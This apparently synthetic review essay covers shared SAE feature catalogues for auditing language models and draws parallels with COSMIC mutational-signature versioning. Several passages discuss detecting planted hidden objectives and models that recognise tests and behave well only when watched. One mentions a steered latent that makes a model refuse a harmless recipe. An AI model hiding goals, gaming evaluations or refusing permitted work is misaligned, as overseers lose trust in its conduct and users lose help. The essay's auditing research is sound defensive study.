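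A linear fit can also hide a real difference. Suppose the atlas has a latent for protests, and the new model has its own direction for disorder, which it activates at half strength whenever a text is about protests. The best T adds half of the disorder direction to the model's protest direction, leaving a residual of zero. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the combined direction is about 1.12 times as long as the protest direction alone, which raises the support score by only 0.11. A refitting program makes a similar error when it assigns mutations from an unlisted process to known signatures. The residual can reveal only behavior that the panel's code does not predict on the text used for the fit.

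### Two models outside the panel

Wu and Che worked with five instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained their two atlases on 150 million tokens each. They left Mistral out of Atlas A and Qwen out of Atlas B, so each of these two models was in the panel for one atlas and new to the other.

To measure the fit, they replaced a model's activations with the atlas reconstruction and compared its next-word predictions before and after. Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. Mistral attached reasonably well, with a KL of 0.43, close to the 0.44 that OLMo had as a panel member. Qwen fit much worse as a newcomer, with a KL of 1.25, than as a panel member, with 0.18.

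| | Mistral in the panel | Mistral as a newcomer | Qwen in the panel | Qwen as a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in next-word loss (nats) | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.04 |
| Variance unexplained | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Wu and Che conclude that much of what Qwen represents lies outside the other four models. The comparison rules out the simplest alternative, that the atlas design can't fit Qwen at all. But panel members have two other advantages, since their own activations help determine the code and their decoders train together with the dictionary. Mistral's figures suggest how much a fairly typical model's loss rises without these advantages. Qwen's loss rose far more, so something does set Qwen apart, but it need not be missing concepts. Wu and Che note that a few coordinates with enormous values are the hardest part of an activation to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. A poor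 fit on those could badly damage predictions even if no concept were missing.

The same table shows that the atlas leaves 31% to 53% of the variance unexplained even in models it was trained on, which casts doubt on Wu and Che's description of the residual's features as "panel-uncovered by construction". Mistral's residual would be about three fifths as large if Mistral were in the panel, and Qwen's nearly three quarters as large. Much of a new model's residual may therefore be material that the panel models also have but the atlas failed to capture for any of them. An auditor could check this by training residual SAEs for the panel models too and setting aside any feature that also appears there.

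### Finding a planted objective

Wu and Che tested the residual on behavior they had planted. They gave Mistral and Qwen three objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and inserting advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each objective came from a LoRA, a small addition to a model's weights that takes little compute to train. The altered models showed the planted behavior on audit prompts but not on matched control prompts.

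For each altered model, Wu and Che fitted a new T on neutral text, then trained a residual SAE with 4,096 latents on a few hundred audit and control transcripts. They ranked the latents by how much more active they were on the audit transcripts. In all six runs, three for each model, a latent for the planted objective ranked first for each of the three objectives. In Mistral, the best latent from an ordinary SAE had an average rank of 12 across the objectives, and the best from a crosscoder that paired Mistral with Llama averaged 9.

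This is a good result, but the task was easier than a real audit because the transcripts already contained the planted behavior. For the dessert brand in Mistral, 9,991 of the 17,056 token positions came from audit transcripts. An auditor who had such transcripts could learn about Lunaria Mousse by reading them. The experiment shows that the residual can locate the internal representation of a known behavior, which is useful for explaining or suppressing it, but not that an auditor could discover an unknown one.

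The comparison with the other methods is also uneven. The baselines were trained on 400 million tokens, far more text than the transcripts contain. A dictionary of 4,096 latents for general text is unlikely to include one for an invented dessert, while the residual SAE had little else to learn. The obvious control would be an ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts without first subtracting the atlas. Wu and Che argue that the subtraction matters because it removes common words and assistant phrasing that would otherwise compete for latents. That is plausible, but their experiment can't separate this effect from the choice of training text. They also ran the baselines only on Mistral, and the atlas clearly did better only on the ranking. The median ratio of audit to control activity, over each method's top six latents, was 8.5 for the atlas, 9.7 for the ordinary SAE and 10.7 for the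 crosscoder.

Wu and Che then suppressed the top six latents while the models wrote. At a strength of −14, the models still pursued their objectives in 59% of answers. That share fell to 5% at −15 and zero at −16. In the control answers, the share started and stayed at zero, so it could not have revealed any damage. Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic, and they recommend it for diagnosis rather than repair.

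Evidence also suggests that planted objectives are unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. It subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. The average difference pointed to the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated. Adding this difference to a model's activations while it wrote about other things produced text like its training data. An AI agent with access to these clues identified the broad objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

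This probably happened because all the training examples shared one subject, so the model learned to lean towards that subject everywhere. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the intended behavior. Wu and Che planted objectives that are just as narrow, and they have not tested the atlas on an objective that arose in ordinary training.

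### A finding that depends on the panel

Wu and Che also trained residual SAEs for the unaltered Mistral and Qwen models on neutral text and compared the latents' activity on 96 political transcripts and 96 neutral ones. The atlas latents covered much the same topics for both models, including protests, surveillance and the media. The residual latents differed, with Qwen's including a group for emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights.

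Suppressing this group of latents lowered Qwen's refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, it lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 control questions about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed. The latents evidently affect Qwen's political answers. However, the figures do not measure its usual behavior, because the prompts came from sets on which Qwen always refused or always used the framing. None of the control questions were about politics, so the intervention might also disturb political answers in general.

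The finding depends on the panel, which consists of four models that Wu and Che describe as Western-trained. If the panel had included another model with a training history like Qwen's, the same latents might have become part of the atlas and not stood out. A fault that every panel model has will also look normal. If all four flatter their users, flattery becomes an atlas entry, and a new model's flattery will not produce an unusual residual.

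COSMIC avoids this confusion because its entries come from tumours and nobody assumes a listed process is harmless. SBS4, for example, is well known and still indicates damage from tobacco. A feature catalogue would also need to separate "known" from "safe". Wu and Che suggest building a panel from models that have passed a safety review and looking more closely at anything outside it. The review would then have to catch the faults that all the approved models share.

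### Does the new model need its own encoder?

SharedSAE offers another way to attach a model. Ognev and colleagues freeze the shared dictionary and train an encoder and a decoder for the new model. The original models' joint selection of latents guides the training, but half of the time the new model selects latents alone, much as in SharedSAE's original training. This solo selection made a large difference for Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model that uses a different attention mechanism in most of its layers. Running alone, Qwen3.5-2B reached 97% of the explained variance of a dedicated SAE when its training included solo selection, and 43% when it didn't.

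They compared this with a decoder-only method like Wu and Che's and with a linear alignment based on *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025). The original alignment starts from one SAE with labelled latents. It runs the SAE's model and the new model on the same 500,000 passages and records each coordinate's strongest activation in each passage, which avoids having to align tokens. It then finds the rotation that best maps one set of records onto the other. To find chess in a new Llama model, for example, an auditor takes the SAE's chess latent and rotates it into Llama's coordinates. Puri and colleagues used this method to find Llama neurons that responded to chess commentary, without training a new SAE.

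The table gives the variance each method explains as a share of what a dedicated SAE explains. Gemma was added to a dictionary trained on the other three models, and Qwen3.5 was added to one trained on all four.

| What the auditor fits | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Decoder only | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Linear alignment | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Ognev and colleagues implemented the two rival methods themselves, on their own dictionary, and Puri and colleagues designed theirs for finding and steering concepts, not for reconstruction. The differences still matter to anyone who treats the residual as a warning. A dedicated SAE leaves about 18% of Gemma's variance unexplained. The residual would be about 19% with a trained encoder and decoder, 34% with a decoder alone, and 43% with linear alignment. An auditor could therefore more than double the part of the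 model that appears foreign by changing only how they attach the model to the catalogue.

Work by Ognev and colleagues suggests that some of Qwen's poor fit in Atlas B comes from using a decoder alone. They left Qwen3-1.7B out of training, and when they later gave it its own encoder, the result explained about 97% as much variance as a dedicated SAE. The comparison is loose, because Qwen3-1.7B is smaller and newer than the Qwen model Wu and Che studied.

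The two methods are closer when an auditor only needs to read which entries are active. The median correlation between Gemma's activity on a latent and the original models' was 0.79 with a trained encoder and 0.72 with linear alignment. An auditor might use linear alignment for a first look and train an encoder before interpreting the residual. Training is fairly quick for models of this size, taking 45 to 49 minutes on one graphics processor for each model left out.

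The trained encoder has its own weakness, because training rewards it for selecting the same latents as the original models, whether or not the new model uses them. Almost any model that has processed the word "bomb" holds some trace of it, which an encoder could use to activate a bomb-making latent that plays no part in the model's answers. Attaching a model with random weights would again serve as a control. Encouragingly, the method worked for an instruction-tuned Llama, even though all the models in the dictionary were base models.

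### Shared features that look exclusive

An auditor can also look for new features inside a single crosscoder by comparing the lengths of each latent's directions. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and showed that the original crosscoder loss makes this check unreliable.

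One fault, complete shrinkage, comes from the penalty on the length of each direction. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the latent's own strength is 1, and the penalty weight is 0.5. If b is the feature's strength in a model, training chooses the length d that minimises

(b − d)² + 0.5d

The answer is d = b − 0.25, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.75 and the base direction gets zero, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too.

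The other fault is latent decoupling, in which a feature that both models have can be split into two that each seem exclusive to one model. This can happen because the loss doesn't favor a shared latent over two separate ones. At strength 1, a shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds a penalty of 2λ, and two separate latents, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, add the same total. BatchTopK avoids much of this because it limits the number of active latents, and a shared latent takes up one place instead of two. It also doesn't directly penalize length.

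Minder and colleagues detect both faults with a method they call latent scaling. They take a latent's direction in the chat model and find the multiple β of it that best fits each model's activations. The ratio of the two multiples,

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have equally. In the example above it is 0.2, which is the feature's true relative strength. Computing the ratio separately for the reconstruction and for the error shows which fault occurred.

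The original loss produced 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed this test. Most of the latents that looked exclusive in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected behavior. They added the chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model into two halves. Near the start of an answer, the half that leaned more closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With the original loss, the difference in length did not identify the important latents.

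Wu and Che chose BatchTopK partly because of these results, but it does not solve every problem. Measured over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the model's behavior as the latents did. A comparison based on catalogue entries alone would miss that part.

### Reserving places for differences

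Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder tends to favour shared features because a shared latent reduces the error for both models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divide the dictionary before training. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, published in February 2026, some latents belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest to both:

x̂(A) = shared latents + latents of A

x̂(B) = shared latents + latents of B

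The error for model B never affects the latents reserved for A, so nothing pushes those latents to become shared. In the main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, to itself.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also usually mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these extra false alarms because they too think a miss is the worse error in an audit.

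They then compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B. One of Qwen's reserved latents was for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening this latent made Qwen write something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Other latents covered the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama's reserved latents included one for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder found only one version of the Chinese political feature, and that version was less exclusive to Qwen.

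This agrees with what Wu and Che found in an older Qwen model using a different method, which makes both results more credible. However, both teams already had politics in mind. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the idea from earlier research, and Wu and Che compared political transcripts with neutral ones. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, is a better example of discovery because it turned up something Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected, a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it had been asked for.

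But Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most latents in the reserved parts correspond to no meaningful difference in behavior. The design creates thousands of exclusive slots whether or not the models differ in that many ways, and training fills them regardless. The results also vary between runs. The broad Chinese political latent appeared with all three seeds, but the one for American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese ones appeared with only two.

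To check exclusivity independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models, used it to translate a latent's direction from one to the other, and strengthened the direction in both. A language model then rated how similar the effects were, and less similar effects gave a higher exclusivity score. One latent with the highest possible score made Llama write about floating islands. In Qwen, the translated direction produced broken sentences about "the user". Qwen presumably has the concept of a floating island, so the score may only show that the linear map failed for this direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly note that when a latent is exclusive, the other model has no matching direction but may still have the concept.

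A feature can also seem specific to one model because the test text contains too few examples of it. Ognev and colleagues classified the latents of their shared dictionary by which models used them, first on 20,000 tokens and then on 100,000. Of the latents that seemed specific to one model on the smaller sample, only 22% were still specific on the larger one, while 36% were shared and 42% were too rare to count as used by any model. The transcripts in Wu and Che's dessert test were about as long as the smaller sample. Before reporting a feature as specific to a new model, an auditor should look for it in the other models, using plenty of text chosen to activate it.

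## Revising the catalogue and settling disputes over it

Two auditors could examine the same model with the same method and still report different features if they used different editions of the catalogue. Cancer researchers already have this problem. COSMIC has revised its signatures eight times since the first release in 2013, and other groups publish catalogues that conflict with COSMIC's.

### Nine releases

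| Version | Date | Examples of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2013 | First release |
| 2 | March 2015 | 30 substitution signatures |
| 3 | May 2019 | 49 substitution signatures, plus doublets and indels (small insertions and deletions) |
| 3.1 | June 2020 (announced in July) | Five substitution signatures, including SBS88 |
| 3.2 | March 2021 | Six substitution signatures |
| 3.3 | May 2022 | SBS95, a possible artefact |
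| 3.4 | October 2023 | SBS96; SBS40 split into three |
| 3.5 | November 2025 | SBS108 and ID24 |
| 3.6 | May 2026 | SBS111 |

COSMIC curates the signatures with the research initiative Cancer Grand Challenges, the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a laboratory at University College London and Ludmil Alexandrov's laboratory at the University of California. The curators draw on one large shared analysis of cancer genomes and on selected papers, often about exposures that the shared analysis did not capture. Alexandrov's laboratory also develops SigProfiler, the software behind most of the entries, and co-led the study that proposed SBS111. His group therefore has a lot of influence over what counts as a signature, but COSMIC also accepts entries from competing groups, including SBS96 from Degasperi and colleagues.

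Version 3 kept the existing numbers and extended them. According to COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures Update* (2019), when a signature is split, each part keeps the original number and gains a letter, as with SBS17a and SBS17b. But a letter doesn't always mean a split. In 2021, COSMIC added SBS10c and SBS10d, which come from the same type of copying fault as SBS10a and SBS10b but in a different enzyme. Users therefore can't tell from the label alone whether the older entry included the newer one.

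An entry's status can change too. COSMIC's *Signatures of Mutational Processes in Human Cancer* (2015), which is still online, was meant to contain only validated signatures. Its Signature 27 is now SBS27 and marked as a possible sequencing artefact. The catalogue can also grow without data from new tumours. The curators found SBS92, SBS93 and SBS94 by reanalysing the data behind version 3 with newer software.

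The new entries in versions 3.5 and 3.6 came from studies of particular cancers. COSMIC lists SBS108 in colorectal tumours with unstable repeated sequences, and COSMIC's *ID24* (2026) describes an indel signature in lung cancers of people who never smoked. The causes of both are unknown. By version 3.5, the catalogue also covered changes in RNA. The profile in COSMIC's *RNA-SBS3* (2025) has 192 channels instead of 96 because RNA is single-stranded, so researchers can tell which base changed.

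Version 3.6 added SBS111, the colorectal signature first called SBS_D, as an official entry. COSMIC's *SBS111* (2026) cites a preprint. AZoLifeSciences' *Researchers Reveal Overlooked Colorectal Cancer DNA Repair Breakdown Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the study did not appear in a journal until 12 August, three months later. The entry mentions a suspected link to the DNA-copying enzyme POLD1 and records no replication in other studies. COSMIC is evidently willing to admit an entry early as long as users can see how limited the evidence is.

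### The entry that became three

SBS40 was a flat signature, so it was hard to distinguish from other flat ones. Jin and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.88 to SBS3 and 0.83 to SBS5. The consortium behind the 2020 analysis had assigned SBS40 to nearly every type of tumour, which Jin and colleagues believe was a mistake.

Jin and colleagues tested the consortium's published exposures by building artificial tumours from them, extracting signatures from those tumours, and comparing the results with signatures extracted from the real ones. The two sets should have matched if the exposures were correct, but the artificial tumours contained too much SBS40 in most cancer types. Jin and colleagues also found that SBS40 rose and fell with the indel signature ID5 in kidney and bladder cancers, but not in other cancers. Their own program assigned SBS40 only to those two cancers and gave it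 a different profile, with 57% of its mutations at T bases instead of 41%.

A large study of clear cell kidney cancer then changed the entry itself. Cancer Research UK (2024) describes how the researchers found one signature linked to kidney cancers in all 11 countries they studied. This was SBS40b, one of three parts into which the larger collection of tumours let them separate SBS40. In these cancers, the three parts accounted for about 30%, 20% and 3% of the mutations on average. COSMIC's *SBS40a* (2025), COSMIC's *SBS40c* (2025) and the entry for SBS40b record how each part relates to the old profile:

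| Entry | Similarity to the old SBS40 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| SBS40a | 0.91 | Clear cell kidney cancer; can be attributed in many other types |
| SBS40b | 0.88 | Clear cell kidney cancer |
| SBS40c | 0.86 | Clear cell kidney cancer |
| All three combined | 0.96 | – |

SBS40b is no more similar to the old SBS40 than SBS3 is, although SBS3 has a different origin. Nobody could tell from the profiles alone which entries descend from SBS40, so the catalogue has to record their descent.

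The split also doesn't settle the earlier disagreement. COSMIC allows SBS40a in many cancer types, while Jin and colleagues found SBS40 in only two. Their test used the undivided entry, so someone would need to repeat it with the three new profiles.

### An entry that nobody could check

SBS25, a signature from Hodgkin lymphoma cell lines, was already in the 2015 release as Signature 25. Alexandrov and colleagues could not confirm it because they had no matching tumours. The curators could have removed it, but failing to find a signature is evidence against it only if the data include matching tumours.

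COSMIC's *SBS25* (2025) keeps the profile and the comment that it has appeared only in cell lines, and adds chemotherapy as a possible cause.

This entry is now inconsistent. The comment still limits SBS25 to Hodgkin cell lines, but newer charts on the same page show where its mutations fall in the genomes of oesophageal cancers. Either the signature also occurs in those cancers, or a program assigned it to them by mistake. Readers cannot tell which from the comment, and because it is undated, they may not realise that it could be older than the charts.

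### One set for all organs, or one for each?

In 2020, Degasperi and colleagues published a framework that extracts signatures separately for each organ. They found that a signature's profile often differed somewhat between organs, and proposed keeping the organ-specific versions, with links to a common reference signature. Such variation is biologically plausible because organs differ in which genes are active and how well they repair DNA, so the same damage could leave slightly different mutations.

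*Signal*, the team's online tool, fits a tumour with signatures from its own organ. *Mapping molecular subtype specific alterations in breast cancer brain metastases* used *Signal*'s breast signatures for tumours in the brain, because the cancers had started in the breast. The user has to know where a cancer began, which is not always obvious from where it was found.

Jin and colleagues reply that the extraction software may have created some of the differences between organs. Ordinary NMF distorts a flat signature differently depending on which other signatures are present with it, and each organ has a different mix.

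Both explanations could be true, and the answer may differ between signatures. A useful test would be to simulate tumours in which a signature has the same profile in every organ, then extract it separately for each organ. If the extracted profiles differed as much as the real ones do, the real differences would not be good evidence of a biological cause. Until someone does this for a given signature, it makes sense to keep one main entry and store the organ versions under it. Merging the versions would lose information, and numbering them separately would imply that the differences between them are biological before anyone has shown it.

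### A rival list of indel signatures

Jin and colleagues reanalysed more than 2,700 cancer genomes and published their own catalogue. They left nearly all of COSMIC's substitution profiles unchanged but rebuilt the indel list. They recovered 16 of the 18 entries in modified form, dropped ID15 and ID16 as likely artefacts, and added nine signatures, for a total of 25.

The best-supported of the nine is probably ID11b, in which most mutations insert an extra T. It occurs alongside known tobacco signatures, and cells exposed to dibenz[a,h]anthracene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, gained similar insertions, though benzo[a]pyrene, another such chemical, did not produce the pattern. ID11b has a similarity of 0.94 to the existing ID11, so a rule based only on similarity would have rejected it. The other eight are much less like any mixture of COSMIC entries, but not all of them have such evidence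 about their cause.

The case for removing ID15 is less certain. *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures*, the 2026 study of 16 cancer types, found ID15 again in data from 10,983 patients. This could mean that ID15 is real, or that the same technical fault affected both collections. Flagging ID15 as an artefact is better than deleting it, because a curator can easily remove the flag if new evidence appears.

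### Changing the channels

Koh, Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A redefined InDel taxonomy provides insights into mutational signatures*, argue that the standard indel channels hide real differences. DNA often contains runs of one base, such as TTTTTTT, and copying can add or drop a T. COSMIC's scheme has 83 channels, one of which holds every deletion of a single T from a run of six or more. But cells with faulty mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors, make more of these errors in longer runs.

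Suppose that healthy cells have 80 deletions in runs of six or seven Ts and 20 in longer runs, while cells with a repair fault have 20 in the shorter runs and 80 in the longer ones. The standard scheme counts all 100 deletions in one channel, so the two profiles have a cosine similarity of 1. Separate channels for the shorter and longer runs would lower the similarity to 0.47.

Koh and colleagues edited a human cell line to disable repair genes, introduce faults into copying enzymes, or both. They first designed 476 channels, which also took neighbouring bases into account, then reduced these to 89 after checking which ones held useful numbers of mutations in 18,522 tumours. The average similarity between the edited cells and unedited controls was 0.89 with the standard channels and 0.68 with the new ones. They extracted two signatures from the experimental data with the standard channels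 and four with the new ones. The four matched what they expected from the edits.

They then extracted 37 indel signatures, 27 of them new, from 4,775 tumours of seven types. They gave the signatures the prefix InD to avoid confusion with COSMIC's ID entries.

COSMIC defends its scheme as a compromise. It limited the number of channels because most genomes contain few indels, and it acknowledges in its entry for ID24 that others may prefer different classifications. The small number of indels is a weak argument against this proposal, because 89 channels spread the data only slightly more thinly than 83. The main drawback is that existing counts can't be converted to the new channels. Laboratories can't tell from a count of 100 deletions in runs of six or more how many were in runs of eight, so each would have to return to its original list of mutations and count again.

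The experiments provide strong evidence that the old channels are inadequate for repair faults. They provide less evidence about the 27 new signatures, many of which have nothing to do with the edited genes. COSMIC still used the 83 channels in version 3.6. It could publish both schemes side by side for a few years so that users could compare them before old results became hard to read.

### New compared with what?

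The 2026 study of 10,983 patients reports 134 signatures, 26 of them new to COSMIC:

| Type of mutation | Signatures found | New to COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Single-base substitutions | 67 | 3 |
| Doublet substitutions | 19 | 8 |
| Small indels | 18 | 4 |
| Copy number changes | 20 | 1 |
| Structural variations (large rearrangements) | 10 | 10 |

Only nine of the 26 had never appeared in any earlier study. The figure of 26 also depends on the COSMIC release used for comparison. The researchers describe COSMIC as of version 3.3 and count SBS96 as new, but SBS96 entered COSMIC in version 3.4, more than two years before the study appeared. One of the new indel signatures also entered in that version, according to COSMIC's *ID21* (2025).

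The choice of channels also affects how many signatures a study finds. The study found 18 indel signatures using COSMIC's 83 indel channels. Koh and colleagues, using their own 89 channels, found 37 in fewer than half as many tumours from the same national genome project. The two studies covered different cancers and used different methods, so the channels may not explain the whole gap, but the number of known signatures clearly depends on more than biology.

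Two of COSMIC's signatures, SBS24 and SBS29, were not active in any of the patients. COSMIC links SBS24 to aflatoxin, a poison from mould, and SBS29 to chewing tobacco. Both exposures are probably rare among British patients, so the absence of these signatures is a reason to record where they occur rather than to remove them from the catalogue.

The study also disputes several proposed causes. For instance, it found no link between the chemotherapy drug 5-fluorouracil and either part of SBS17, although in laboratory experiments the drug had produced the T>G mutations typical of SBS17b. Curators of a catalogue need to be able to revise a signature's proposed cause without changing its profile.

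### What revision costs users

Labels are the most obvious source of confusion. In 2022, Degasperi and colleagues published a kidney cancer signature as SBS141, which COSMIC lists as SBS96. A search for either name alone would miss part of the literature.

One label with two meanings is worse, because a reader may not notice. COSMIC's *SBS95* (2025) describes SBS95 as a possible sequencing artefact from a Japanese liver cancer project, while Jin and colleagues use the label for a new signature that they consider real. COSMIC also uses ID24 for the signature from people who never smoked, while Jin and colleagues use it for one of three parts of the old ID4.

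Splitting a signature makes older results hard to update. The 2026 study still reports SBS40 as one signature. If it assigned 530 mutations in a tumour to SBS40, the average shares in kidney cancer would suggest 300 for SBS40a, 200 for SBS40b and 30 for SBS40c. But a particular tumour may not match these averages. Fitting the new entries may also shift mutations to or from SBS5 and other flat signatures, so the total might no longer be 530. The only reliable way to update the result is to refit the tumour's mutations using the new entries.

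COSMIC's download page holds the numerical profiles from every release, so a user who cites version 3.3 can retrieve exactly those numbers. But COSMIC does not version the proposed causes. For that reason, Rozen Lab (2026), which maintains a software package containing the signatures, has stopped updating the causes, though it keeps each release as a separate data object. The cause of SBS30, for example, was unknown in 2015, and later experiments linked it to faults in the repair gene NTHL1. A clinical report that mentions "SBS30" could therefore mean quite different things depending on when someone wrote it.

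Other text also changes between releases. The page for ID21 is labelled version 3.5, from November 2025, but it cites a paper from 2026, so someone must have edited it after the release. The correction was helpful, but a user who cited "version 3.5" could not retrieve the earlier wording.

Small technical errors can have similar effects. For almost four weeks after the release of version 3.6, some download files listed their rows in an inconsistent order. The values were correct, but a program that identified channels by row number could have mixed them up. Licensing constraints can also reduce access, and they led Genomics England (2026) to remove COSMIC annotations from one of its tools. Those annotations described individual mutations, not signatures, but a feature catalogue with restrictive terms could leave auditors unable to repeat old work in the same way.

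### How feature collections handle versions now

Public collections of model features are mostly organised by dictionary. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, gives each latent an address made up of the model, the dictionary and the latent's number. The address identifies the latent precisely and stays valid as long as the dictionary does. But users can generate new descriptions for a latent, so the address doesn't identify which description an auditor relied on.

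Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, is a new set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models rather than a revision of the original Gemma Scope, and the numbering does not link latents in the two sets. Qwen-Scope, a 2026 collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, has its own separate numbering. The numbering also does not match between Wu and Che's two atlases, even though they share three of their four reference models, because each atlas came from its own training run.

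These collections are good archives. Google distributes its dictionaries through Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that gives every change to a file its own identifier, so an auditor can cite an exact copy. But the collections lack decisions about which patterns are the same entry and records of when those decisions changed, both of which COSMIC's curators provide.

### Rules for a feature catalogue

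A feature's identifier should be permanent and carry no meaning. If curators retire feature F-004217, no other feature should receive that number. The identifier should also be separate from the latent's position in the dictionary file. A row-order error like COSMIC's would do more damage in a feature catalogue, because software usually finds a latent by its row number and could attach a phishing feature's description to a feature about recipes. Groups that publish rival entries should use their own prefix, as Koh and colleagues did with InD.

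Curators should store splits as links between entries instead of relying on letters. If they split a feature for refusing requests into one for dangerous requests and one for private information, the old entry should remain readable, link to both new entries, and carry a warning that earlier findings need a new analysis. Adding an entry can require the same warning. Because of feature absorption, training a dictionary with a new latent for the word "short" may stop the "starts with S" latent from responding to that word. The older latent would then need a new record even if its description stayed the same.

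The flag on a possible artefact should include a reason and a date, so curators can reverse the decision. The catalogue can also keep disputed explanations. COSMIC's *DBS12* (2026) lists the cause of a doublet signature as unknown, but quotes a suggestion that it arises when many single substitutions happen to fall next to each other. A similar note that a supposed deception feature might only track fictional dialogue would help an auditor.

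Each release should freeze the descriptions and evidence together with the dictionary, the encoders and the program that aligns the text. An audit could then cite everything that affects its result, as in this invented example:

| Part of the citation | Example |
|---|---|
| Catalogue release | 2.1 |
| Feature | F-004217 |
| Description | Revision 3 |
| Model and layer | Exact model version, layer 20 |
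| Attachment | Checksum of the encoder and decoder files |

The checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would show whether anyone had changed the file. Curators could still correct mistakes between releases by adding a dated revision instead of overwriting the old text. They should also keep the text used to test each feature and, if possible, access to the models. Anyone who later wanted to change how the catalogue aligns tokens or which layer it covers would need these to recompute the activations, much as a laboratory needs its original list of mutations to use new indel channels. Recomputing them may be impossible if a company has withdrawn the model.

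New generations of models need a separate policy because they arrive much faster than new kinds of tumour. Retraining the dictionary for each one would destroy most continuity, since many latents change even between two runs on the same model and text. Curators could instead attach each new model to the frozen dictionary and publish the result as a minor release, keeping every existing number unchanged. SharedSAE's results with Qwen3.5-2B suggest this can work even when the new model has a somewhat different design.

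Eventually, the dictionary would leave too much of the new models unexplained. If several of them had similar features in their residuals, curators could test these features and add them under new numbers. A full retraining would be a major release, with a table listing which old entries had a close match, which had split, and which had no match. The old release would need to remain usable so that auditors could run both on the same model and see whether a changed finding came from the model or the catalogue.

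## What a shared catalogue would add to a safety audit

Careful versioning is worth the effort only if auditors can learn something from the catalogue that they could not learn more easily another way. They would mainly want to know whether a model has a feature for deception, awareness of being tested or a hidden goal. They would also want to know how strongly the feature responds and how the model compares with others.

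A shared catalogue lets an auditor compare a new model with reference models, which a private dictionary cannot do. In an invented example, a new model's feature for "this conversation is a test" is active in 300 of 1,000 safety tests and 20 of 1,000 ordinary conversations. This difference may not be a concern, because safety tests are often contrived and any model might register this. If the catalogue shows that the feature is active in 280 to 320 of 1,000 safety tests for the reference models, the new model is ordinary in this respect, but if the range is 40 to 60, the auditor has a reason to investigate. The auditor would then suppress the feature and see whether the model behaves worse, because a model can represent a test as artificial without changing its answers.

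### Features in system cards

Developers often release a new model with a system card that describes its capabilities and risks. Anthropic has used features in its work on these cards to study test awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE latents whose activity on transcripts of misalignment tests had increased during training. Some of these latents responded to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed such latents, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This experiment provides most of the evidence, since the latents' descriptions alone would have been weak evidence, but it can't fully distinguish a loss of test awareness from a general disturbance of the model. The researchers also compared the model only with its own earlier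 versions, so an outsider could not tell whether its test awareness was unusual.

In its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that has no fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written explanation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In the audit, some explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as an evaluation, although its answers did not mention this.

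This training does not directly reward explanations for being true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. They also found that the explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

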